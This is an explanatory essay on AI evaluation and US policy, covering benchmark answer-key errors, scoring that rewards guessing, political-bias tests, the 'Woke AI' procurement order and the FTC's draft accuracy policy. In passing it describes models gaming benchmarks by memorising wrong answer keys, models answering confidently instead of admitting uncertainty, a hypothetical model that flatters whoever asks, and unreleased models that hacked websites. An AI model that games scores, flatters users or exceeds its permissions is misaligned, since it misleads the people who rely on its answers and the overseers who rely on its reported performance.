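Easier tests have errors too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues re-examined 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose scores developers quoted for years. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

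### The highest score a correct model can get

As with the radiologists' labels, if 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score only about 90%. A model that scores 95% must have given the benchmark's wrong answer on at least half of those questions. It may have seen the answers in its training data, or learned the same mistakes from a textbook that the benchmark's writers also used.

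*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) reports an error in one of its own expected answers, a speed taken from a published paper. Twelve models had given the correct value and were scoring 49.82% on the problem, while the two that matched the paper's value were scoring 100%.

Errors in the answer key make little difference to how developers read low scores, but they matter much more near the top of the scale. The table assumes that 10% of the keys are wrong and that the model's answers never match a wrong key.

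| True accuracy | Score | Share of marked errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

Most of the 50% model's failures are real mistakes, while most of the 99% model's come from bad questions, and training it to match the answer key on those questions would make it worse. Image tests show a similar effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that on ImageNet-Hard, a test in which models name what is in a picture, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on pictures that reviewers had flagged as mislabelled.

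Wrong keys can also distort rankings. A model that is right 96% of the time and has memorised half of the wrong keys would score 0.9 × 96% + 5% = 91.4% and rank above a model that is always right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests looking for this pattern. If a model often agrees with keyed answers that stronger, independent models reject, its developer should check whether the test or something derived from it has got into the training data. The same comparison helps to find wrong keys. It works better as more models take the test, but less well on misconceptions that all the models share.

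### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns text prediction, the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result builds on an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a "fact" is whatever the source documents contain, as *Innovation* (2026) points out.

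Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Ordinary marking gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

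They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model that is 60% sure now expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

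The September 2025 results for SimpleQA Verified show how much the scoring rule matters. The models tested are now old, but the published figures separate wrong answers from missing ones. The last two columns give the points each model would have earned per 100 questions with a penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | Points if it costs 3 |
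|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −50.5 | −197.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | −5.8 | −52.0 |

o4-mini beats GPT-5 Mini on the share of right answers, although it gives more than three times as many wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 moves from fourth place to second. With a penalty of 3 it comes first, but a model that refused every question would beat all five. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told about a penalty and might have abstained more if they had been. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions.

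Penalties for wrong answers also magnify the effect of errors in the key. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that is always right gets 0.9 points per question under ordinary marking. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, it gets 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At t = 0.9, where the penalty is 9 points, it gets 0, the same as a model that never answers. A benchmark with as many errors as Humanity's Last Exam would therefore need correcting before anyone could sensibly use a strict threshold.

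Some school exams have penalized wrong answers for decades, and the SimpleQA paper suggested a penalty in 2024 after Kalai pointed out that its own combined score could reward guessing. The difficulty is getting people to adopt one. A developer that trains its model to abstain will fall in the rankings while competitors' models go on guessing. Ordinary marking also suits benchmark builders, who can publish a single figure without defending a choice of t. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that OpenAI and Google both advertise accuracy when they launch models, and that European data protection authorities treat accuracy as a remedy for made-up answers. The users who act on wrong guesses have no say in the scoring, and they may not reward abstention either, given how they rate chatbots that disagree with them.

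For this reason, Kalai and colleagues don't think another specialised test of made-up answers would help much, and want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. Artificial Analysis, which publishes widely read rankings of models, took a step in this direction in November 2025. It released AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, and then included it in its overall index. With a one-point penalty, the threshold for answering is only 50%, so a model should still answer when it is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Humanity's Last Exam measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its headline figure is still the share of right answers.

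### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof without an answer key. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether the author is a person or a language model, and repeated guessing does no harm because the kernel rejects failed proofs. The kernel could have a hidden fault, but people can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

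Few subjects allow this. A computer could confirm that a prediction follows from a physicist's equations, but not that the equations describe the world. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of the same kind had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but these didn't fully solve any of the physics problems. The lack of a reliable checker may be one reason.

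Someone still has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions the author has added. Lean's conventions can surprise people. For example, its natural numbers include no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. This makes the statement "(a − b) + b = a for all a and b" false, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that the statement is false, and a careless reader might think the proof had refuted a rule of ordinary arithmetic.

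The same difficulty arises with real problems. In November 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open. The problem concerns which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain given numbers. The proof was valid. But mathematicians soon pointed out that the website's wording allowed 1 as a power, which made the problem much easier than the version in a 1996 paper Erdős co-wrote. They had to go back to his papers to decide which version counted as the open problem.

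## The US purchasing rule for "truth-seeking" AI

Developers can leave politics out of a factuality benchmark, but a government that buys chatbots for its staff and the public has to expect political questions. Since July 2025, the US government has required the language models it buys to be truthful and politically neutral. A vendor whose model breaks the rule can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal, so how officials judge compliance matters.

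### The order and the incidents behind it

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
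- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Because of that last exception, a developer can partly comply through disclosure alone. The order directs officials to accept disclosure of a system prompt, a specification or test results as evidence of transparency, and to avoid requiring the model's parameters where practicable.

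Trump justified the rule with three incidents. One model drew the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings with the wrong race or sex. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" somebody even if doing so would stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no companies, but the historical pictures match those Google's Gemini produced in February 2024. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

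The Gemini pictures are good evidence for the administration's case, because a developer's social aim made a model less accurate. But only those pictures were false. A truthfulness test would have missed the refusal, which was unequal treatment, and the nuclear answer, which was a moral judgment that most people would reject.

The administration also defends the rule as a customer's choice about what to buy. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but must not buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Trump said more bluntly at the signing that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

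The order defines DEI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which anyone who wants truthful AI should oppose. But the definition also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists disagree about how much unconscious bias affects behavior. A truth-seeking model would describe the evidence on each side, but an official could read the order as treating the concept of unconscious bias as dogma.

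### What vendors must disclose

Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies. OMB director Vought's (2025) *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, usually called M-26-04, sets out what agencies must request.

Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and at least one "card" summarising the model or its data. A model card typically describes how the model was trained, its known risks and some benchmark scores. Most large developers already publish documents like these.

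An agency that wants more assurance, such as for a public chatbot, can ask how the developer's training affects factual accuracy, how the system prompt tells the model to handle contradictory information, and which outputs the filters block. It can also ask about changes made to satisfy foreign governments and request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example, but sets no pass mark and doesn't define a fair result.

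The penalties are more definite. Agencies should make these requirements "material" to payment, meaning the government can refuse to pay or end the contract if a vendor won't correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Under the executive order, a vendor that fails to fix a violation within a reasonable time must also pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

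Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that much of the federal government uses. It turned the principles into a standard clause, 552.239-7001, that also covers data protection and foreign AI. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. After heavy criticism from industry, it published a second draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026)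 describes the version GSA adopted.

| | March draft | June draft | Adopted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows both principles | Ensure it follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Neutrality | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogma | Ban on partisan or ideological judgments removed |
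| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not reveal | The same, but it must reveal them if it penalises the contractor for bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a cap set in advance | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

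The March draft was stricter than the order in one way, because GSA left out the exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see. That exception had given developers their easiest way to comply. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but listed ways a contractor might introduce a slant, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the system prompt.

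By autumn, GSA had abandoned most of this. A contractor must still tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. If asked, it must also provide its methods for testing compliance with the "unbiased AI principles". But GSA has deleted the list of those principles from the clause, as Will (2026) points out in *'Hallelujah'*.

The adopted clause has applied to new contracts since 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", an official departure from its existing rules, rather than as a permanent regulation, and plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA scheduled the clause to be added on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

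The executive order still binds agencies whatever GSA puts in its clause, so neutrality remains a condition of purchase. In October the Pentagon's director of contracting policy sent its purchasing officials guidance supporting both principles (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A contractor could therefore comply with GSA's clause and still have an agency reject its model as partisan.

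### Objections from contractors and civil-liberties groups

Many contractors sell services that run on somebody else's model. A consulting firm that builds a benefits chatbot can write the system prompt and choose the documents it retrieves, but it can't retrain the model or see how the developer tested it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that such firms cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. It also warned that, read literally, the June draft would require a separate government version of each commercial model. A developer might prefer to change the version it sells to everyone, and then a purchasing rule would affect the public's chatbots too. (The Federal Trade Commission has since drafted a policy that would reach those directly.)

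The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are too vague for engineers to implement. It also argued that the June draft required contractors to detect and reduce bias, but its neutrality principle seemed to forbid the filters they would use to do so.

The alliance particularly disliked the undisclosed benchmarks and wanted public ones. GSA had a reasonable motive for secrecy, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a bad test. Suppose an agency tries a model on 50 pairs of political prompts and requires fair treatment on at least 95%. The model must then pass at least 48 pairs, since 47 would be 94%. A model that treats 95% of all such pairs fairly would fail this test by chance about 46% of the time. A contractor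 that sees neither the questions nor the pass mark can't tell whether its model failed because of bias or by chance.

All these organisations would save money under a looser rule, so their complaints about cost and liability are predictable. The complaint about vagueness carries more weight because civil-liberties groups share it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that testing models for bias was hard to criticise, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials might refuse to work with a company over content they declared ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the adopted clause left less room for political misuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

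Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She thinks GSA's changes showed how unworkable the order's requirement was, both technically and contractually. Whether it is technically unworkable depends on whether anyone can measure neutrality.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic count bias

Early researchers often gave chatbots the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on a political map. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they could write freely instead of choosing from a list, and that small changes in wording could also have this effect. Few people ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires anyway, so developers have moved to questions and tasks closer to real use.

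OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote five prompts for each topic, ranging from an angry conservative question through a neutral one to an angry liberal one. A version of GPT-5 then graded each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- adding to the user's political anger;
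- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side where several deserve attention;
- refusing to discuss a political topic without good reason.

The GPT-5 models of the time scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

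A month later Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which describes a test that gives a model the same task for opposing sides, for example arguing for the Democratic position on healthcare and then for the Republican one. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two replies in each pair and judged whether the model had engaged with both requests equally well. It separately recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing arguments and whether the model refused.

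Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. Scores for acknowledging opposing arguments were far lower, at 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are now old, but the gap between the two measures shows how much a result depends on the definition of bias.

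Both companies used their own model as the grader, which is a reason to doubt the results. To check Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same pairs, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of them. In an earlier version of the test, human raters agreed with one another on only 85% of pairs. The automated graders are evidently consistent with each other, but they could share a slant.

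Neither test checks whether the replies are true. A model could invent statistics equally for both sides and still get a perfect score for even-handedness.

### What the public sees as slanted

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers for political slant, which produced about 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but many Democrats saw one too. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. They rated xAI's models second, after OpenAI's, for left-wing slant, although Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots.

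These ratings support the administration's claim that chatbots had a noticeable political lean. When the researchers added a few lines of instructions telling the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, people saw less slant in them, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models. A similarly small change to Grok's instructions moved its answers to the right in July 2025.

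*IssueBench* (2025) found a similar result using a different method. Röttger and colleagues combined realistic writing requests with 212 political issues to make about 2.5 million prompts. Models from different companies took very similar positions. These positions were closer to those of Democratic voters than Republican voters on the subset of issues where the researchers could make the comparison.

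Public ratings appeal to a government because they don't rely on a developer's idea of fairness. But an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who holds a false belief, just as the tenant with the disputed deposit trusted a chatbot less because it disagreed. An ambivalent answer may also seem fairer even though it tells the user less.

### The same replies under different tests

Two users might ask loaded questions about laws that require voters to show identification. One asks, "Why do Republicans use ID laws to stop Black people voting?" and the other, "Why do Democrats fight ID laws that stop fraud?"

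A model that agrees with whoever is asking might tell the first user that the laws are a scandal and the second that opposing them is, and give each user four well-written arguments. Anthropic's comparison would probably count the pair as even-handed, because the replies are equally long, detailed and sympathetic. OpenAI's test would mark both replies down for adding to the user's anger and covering only one side. If the public rated the answers, one would seem left-wing and the other right-wing, so their average slant might be close to zero.

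Suppose a second model stays calm with both users and covers both sides, but gives the first user 400 words and the second only 100. Each reply might pass OpenAI's test, which scores one reply at a time. Anthropic's grader compares the two replies, so it would detect that the model had made much less effort for the second user.

Anthropic's separate measure of opposing arguments would catch the first model, but a vendor could report only even-handedness. Vought's memorandum calls for results and methods but doesn't prescribe either. A vendor can therefore choose a test that its model passes, and an agency can choose one that the same model fails.

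Neither reply from the first model would tell the user much about ID laws. In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (2021), Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons studied strict versions of these laws from 2008 to 2018 and found no negative effect on turnout, either overall or for any racial group, and no effect on fraud. A truthful model could give both users that finding and easily remain neutral, because the finding happens to contradict the assumptions in both questions about equally.

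### Reward models that learned only from true and false statements

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay, William Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers, to prefer true statements to false ones. The training data came from TruthfulQA and other collections of mostly everyday and scientific facts. They then gave the reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-wing and one right-wing statement on the same topic.

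On average, the reward models gave higher scores to the left-wing statements, and the larger models generally leaned further left. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

If truthfulness training always had this effect, the order's two principles would conflict in every model. But the result has several possible explanations, which lead to different conclusions.

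Fulay and colleagues looked for political content in the collections of facts and found very little, so an obvious slant is unlikely. But people chose which facts and misconceptions to include, and that choice could favour one side even where the entries don't mention politics.

Another possibility is that true statements in the training data resemble left-wing statements in tone or vocabulary, perhaps because both sound more academic. To check this, the researchers trained much simpler models that could learn only from short runs of words, and these didn't show the same pattern. That is evidence against an explanation based on crude differences in vocabulary, but not against one based on subtler differences. It's also possible that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, wrote more convincing ones for the left.

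The facts may favour the left on some topics. This explanation fits climate well, since the evidence that people are warming the planet is overwhelming and more Republicans than Democrats reject it. But it fits labour unions badly, because whether workers deserve stronger unions is largely a question of values, and a preference about that can't come from knowing more facts.

Finally, the lean may have come from the models' original training on text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 study by Brian Christian and colleagues, makes this more plausible. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about personal agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about community and relationships. The difference persisted even when both were trained on the same preference data. The study wasn't about left and right, but it shows that a reward model can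 get values from the model it was built on, not just from its own training data.

More than one of these explanations is probably correct. The reward models Fulay and colleagues trained were tiny by current standards, so their experiment is a reason to check today's models for the same lean, but it doesn't show that they have it. The most informative part of the result is that the lean appeared on climate but not on the death penalty, which a uniform preference for the left can't explain.

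### When the evidence favours one party

The parties' beliefs fit the evidence unequally on other subjects besides climate, and sometimes the evidence favors Republicans. For example, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, and Republicans support nuclear power more than Democrats do. There is no reason to expect the evidence to favor both parties equally overall.

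Suppose a tester lists 100 factual claims that the parties dispute, and the evidence supports the Democrats on 60 and the Republicans on 40. A model that is always right will side with the Democrats 60 times. If the tester defines neutrality as siding with each party equally often, the model has to give at least ten wrong answers to pass. More generally, if the evidence supports one party on a share s of the questions, a model that answers all of them and sides with each party equally can be right on at most

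1 − |s − 0.5|

of them. For s = 0.6, that is 90%.

The model could instead refuse to answer 20 of the questions on which the Democrats are right. It would then side with each party 40 times without saying anything false, but it would withhold accurate information from the people who asked. Or the tester could drop those 20 questions, and the original model would score as perfectly neutral with the same answers. Whoever picks the questions largely decides how slanted a truthful model looks, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the questions.

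An even-handed rule can produce lopsided results outside AI too. Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues, in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (2024), studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Those who had used pro-Trump hashtags were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had used pro-Biden ones. They had also shared links to much less reliable news sites, even as rated by panels made up only of Republicans. Suspending people for sharing misinformation would therefore have affected more of Trump's supporters even if the moderators hadn't known anyone's politics. The difference in suspensions alone can't show whether Twitter was biased. The same caution applies to the finding that Grok and Perplexity more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

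Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that true political neutrality is impossible for AI and that developers should aim to approximate it. Their argument is persuasive if neutrality means having no effect on anyone's politics. But a model can be neutral in a more modest sense, by applying the same standard of evidence to claims from either party, and this doesn't conflict with truthfulness. The order's wording fits this sense because it prohibits developers from "manipulating" responses and from "intentionally" adding partisan judgments. A model that reports the evidence on climate change does neither. On questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is just, it could set out the main positions without choosing one.

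GSA's adopted clause comes close to this, since it requires accuracy and an admission of uncertainty where the evidence is unclear. Its weak point is the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". If a user asks why summers are getting hotter, an official who regards human-caused climate change as ideology could count the accurate answer as a violation, because the user didn't ask about politics.

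An agency could base a better test on a psychology experiment. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. People thought the study that supported their view was better done. The agency could give a model an invented study with a flaw in its method, then the same study with the result reversed, and compare the model's criticisms. A neutral model should find the same flaw both times. The agency wouldn't have to decide whether the death penalty deters murder to run this test.

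This test would work best where the existing evidence is fairly balanced. A careful reader should be more suspicious of a study that finds smoking harmless than of one that finds it deadly, even if their methods are identical. So the agency would first have to decide which questions are still open, and on politically charged topics that may be what people disagree about.

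## The FTC's draft policy on "suppression of accuracy"

The purchasing rule covers only the AI models that the US government buys. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy for models that companies sell to anyone. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's outputs toward an aim other than the one users expect, without telling them. To apply the policy, the FTC would need some idea of what the system would have answered without steering, and why that answer would have been more accurate.

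### Executive Order 14365

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A president can't cancel state laws by order, but federal statutes override state laws that conflict with them, so the administration looked for conflicts with existing statutes. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

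That wording assumes a model's outputs are truthful until a state requires a change. It also directed the FTC more toward defending a conclusion than investigating a question.

### The argument, step by step

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that affects what the consumer buys or does. The FTC applies this test to AI as follows:

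1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC's evidence includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Customers rely on this. The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that designs its system to pursue a different aim, and doesn't disclose it, therefore misleads customers about something material.
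4. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was obeying a state law.
5. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, so the federal statute preempts it, meaning that the state law has no effect.

One of the FTC's examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company regards as "historical injustices".

Under the draft, hallucinations, or made-up answers caused by the limits of the technology, aren't deceptive in themselves, though a company could still break the law by misstating how often they occur. The FTC also exempts restrictions for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. More generally, it accepts that AI systems have several aims at once and that users often expect this.

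A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so a company can't rely on a line in the terms of service or on a single notice that its advertising later contradicts.

### Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a state law that requires steering is Colorado's 2024 AI act. The act required developers of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that version when the FTC's draft appeared. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026.

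The FTC also objects to the replacement, because a developer might still be liable if its customers use the system in a discriminatory way. In announcing the draft, the FTC (2026) claimed that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. As lawyers describe them, neither version requires a developer to make any output less accurate. The FTC worries that developers will do so anyway to reduce their legal risk.

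Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool in Colorado and adjusts it to avoid a discrimination claim. Employers who expect a ranking based purely on ability might be misled. But if the developer disclosed the adjustment on the screen that shows the ranking, then by the FTC's own reasoning employers would no longer be misled, and the developer would have obeyed both laws. Sayyed (2026) makes this argument in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, and it is hard to answer. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021.

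The FTC could reply that a federal statute can also preempt a state law that obstructs the statute's purpose, even where a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest that the FTC might argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers into changes they can't easily explain. This argument would succeed only if a court accepted it, and the court need not defer to the FTC. Sayyed points out that a policy statement binds nobody, and that to make a binding rule an agency must go through a much longer procedure with hearings and judicial review.

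### The draft and the autumn investigation

The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the draft and took comments until 31 July. It had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026.

The FTC had meanwhile been investigating AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. The demands are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

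These demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, which has nothing to do with ideology. The investigation and the draft both rest on the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices. The marketing material could help the agency show what the companies promised, which is the first step of its argument about steering. But there is no public sign that the FTC wants the documents for that purpose, and it can bring a deception case without a final policy statement.

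### A hiring tool adjusted for fairness

An employer buys a tool that predicts whether applicants would do well in a job. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 are men and 200 are women, and half of each group would do well. The developer notices that the tool wrongly rejects good women twice as often as good men. (This kind of thing happens: Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".) The developer corrects the scoring, with these results:

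| | Men | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well, but rejected | 80 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Would do badly, but recommended | 80 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Before the correction, the tool made 160 + 50 = 210 mistakes, so it was right about 79% of applicants. Afterwards it made 160 + 40 = 200 mistakes and was right about 80%. The developer made the correction to treat the groups more equally, and it also made the tool more accurate.

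It could have gone the other way. If the correction had led the tool to recommend 40 unsuitable women instead of 20, there would have been 220 mistakes and accuracy would have fallen to 78%. The result depends largely on whether the tool had been underrating women. Suppose that women to whom it gives a 40% chance of doing well actually do well 55% of the time. Recommending them then makes the tool more accurate. If only 40% of them do well, recommending them makes it less accurate. (The developer couldn't simply set a lower pass mark for women, because federal law has prohibited that in employment tests since 1991.)

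Some kinds of fairness do reduce accuracy. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that if two groups succeed at different rates, an imperfect tool can't give correct probabilities for both groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. A developer that equalises the errors must accept scores that are wrong for at least one group. The FTC has a reasonable case here, since an employer might well want to know this before relying on the scores.

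The table also depends on knowing which applicants would do well. A real employer has managers' ratings of the people it hired, but no ratings of those it rejected. As with the radiologists' labels, if managers underrate women, correcting the tool for that bias would lower its measured accuracy, even if the employer ended up with better staff.

The best evidence on this problem comes from healthcare. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), studied a commercial tool that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. The tool predicted costs reasonably well, but hospitals wanted to know who was sick. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool gave Black patients lower scores. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black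 patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

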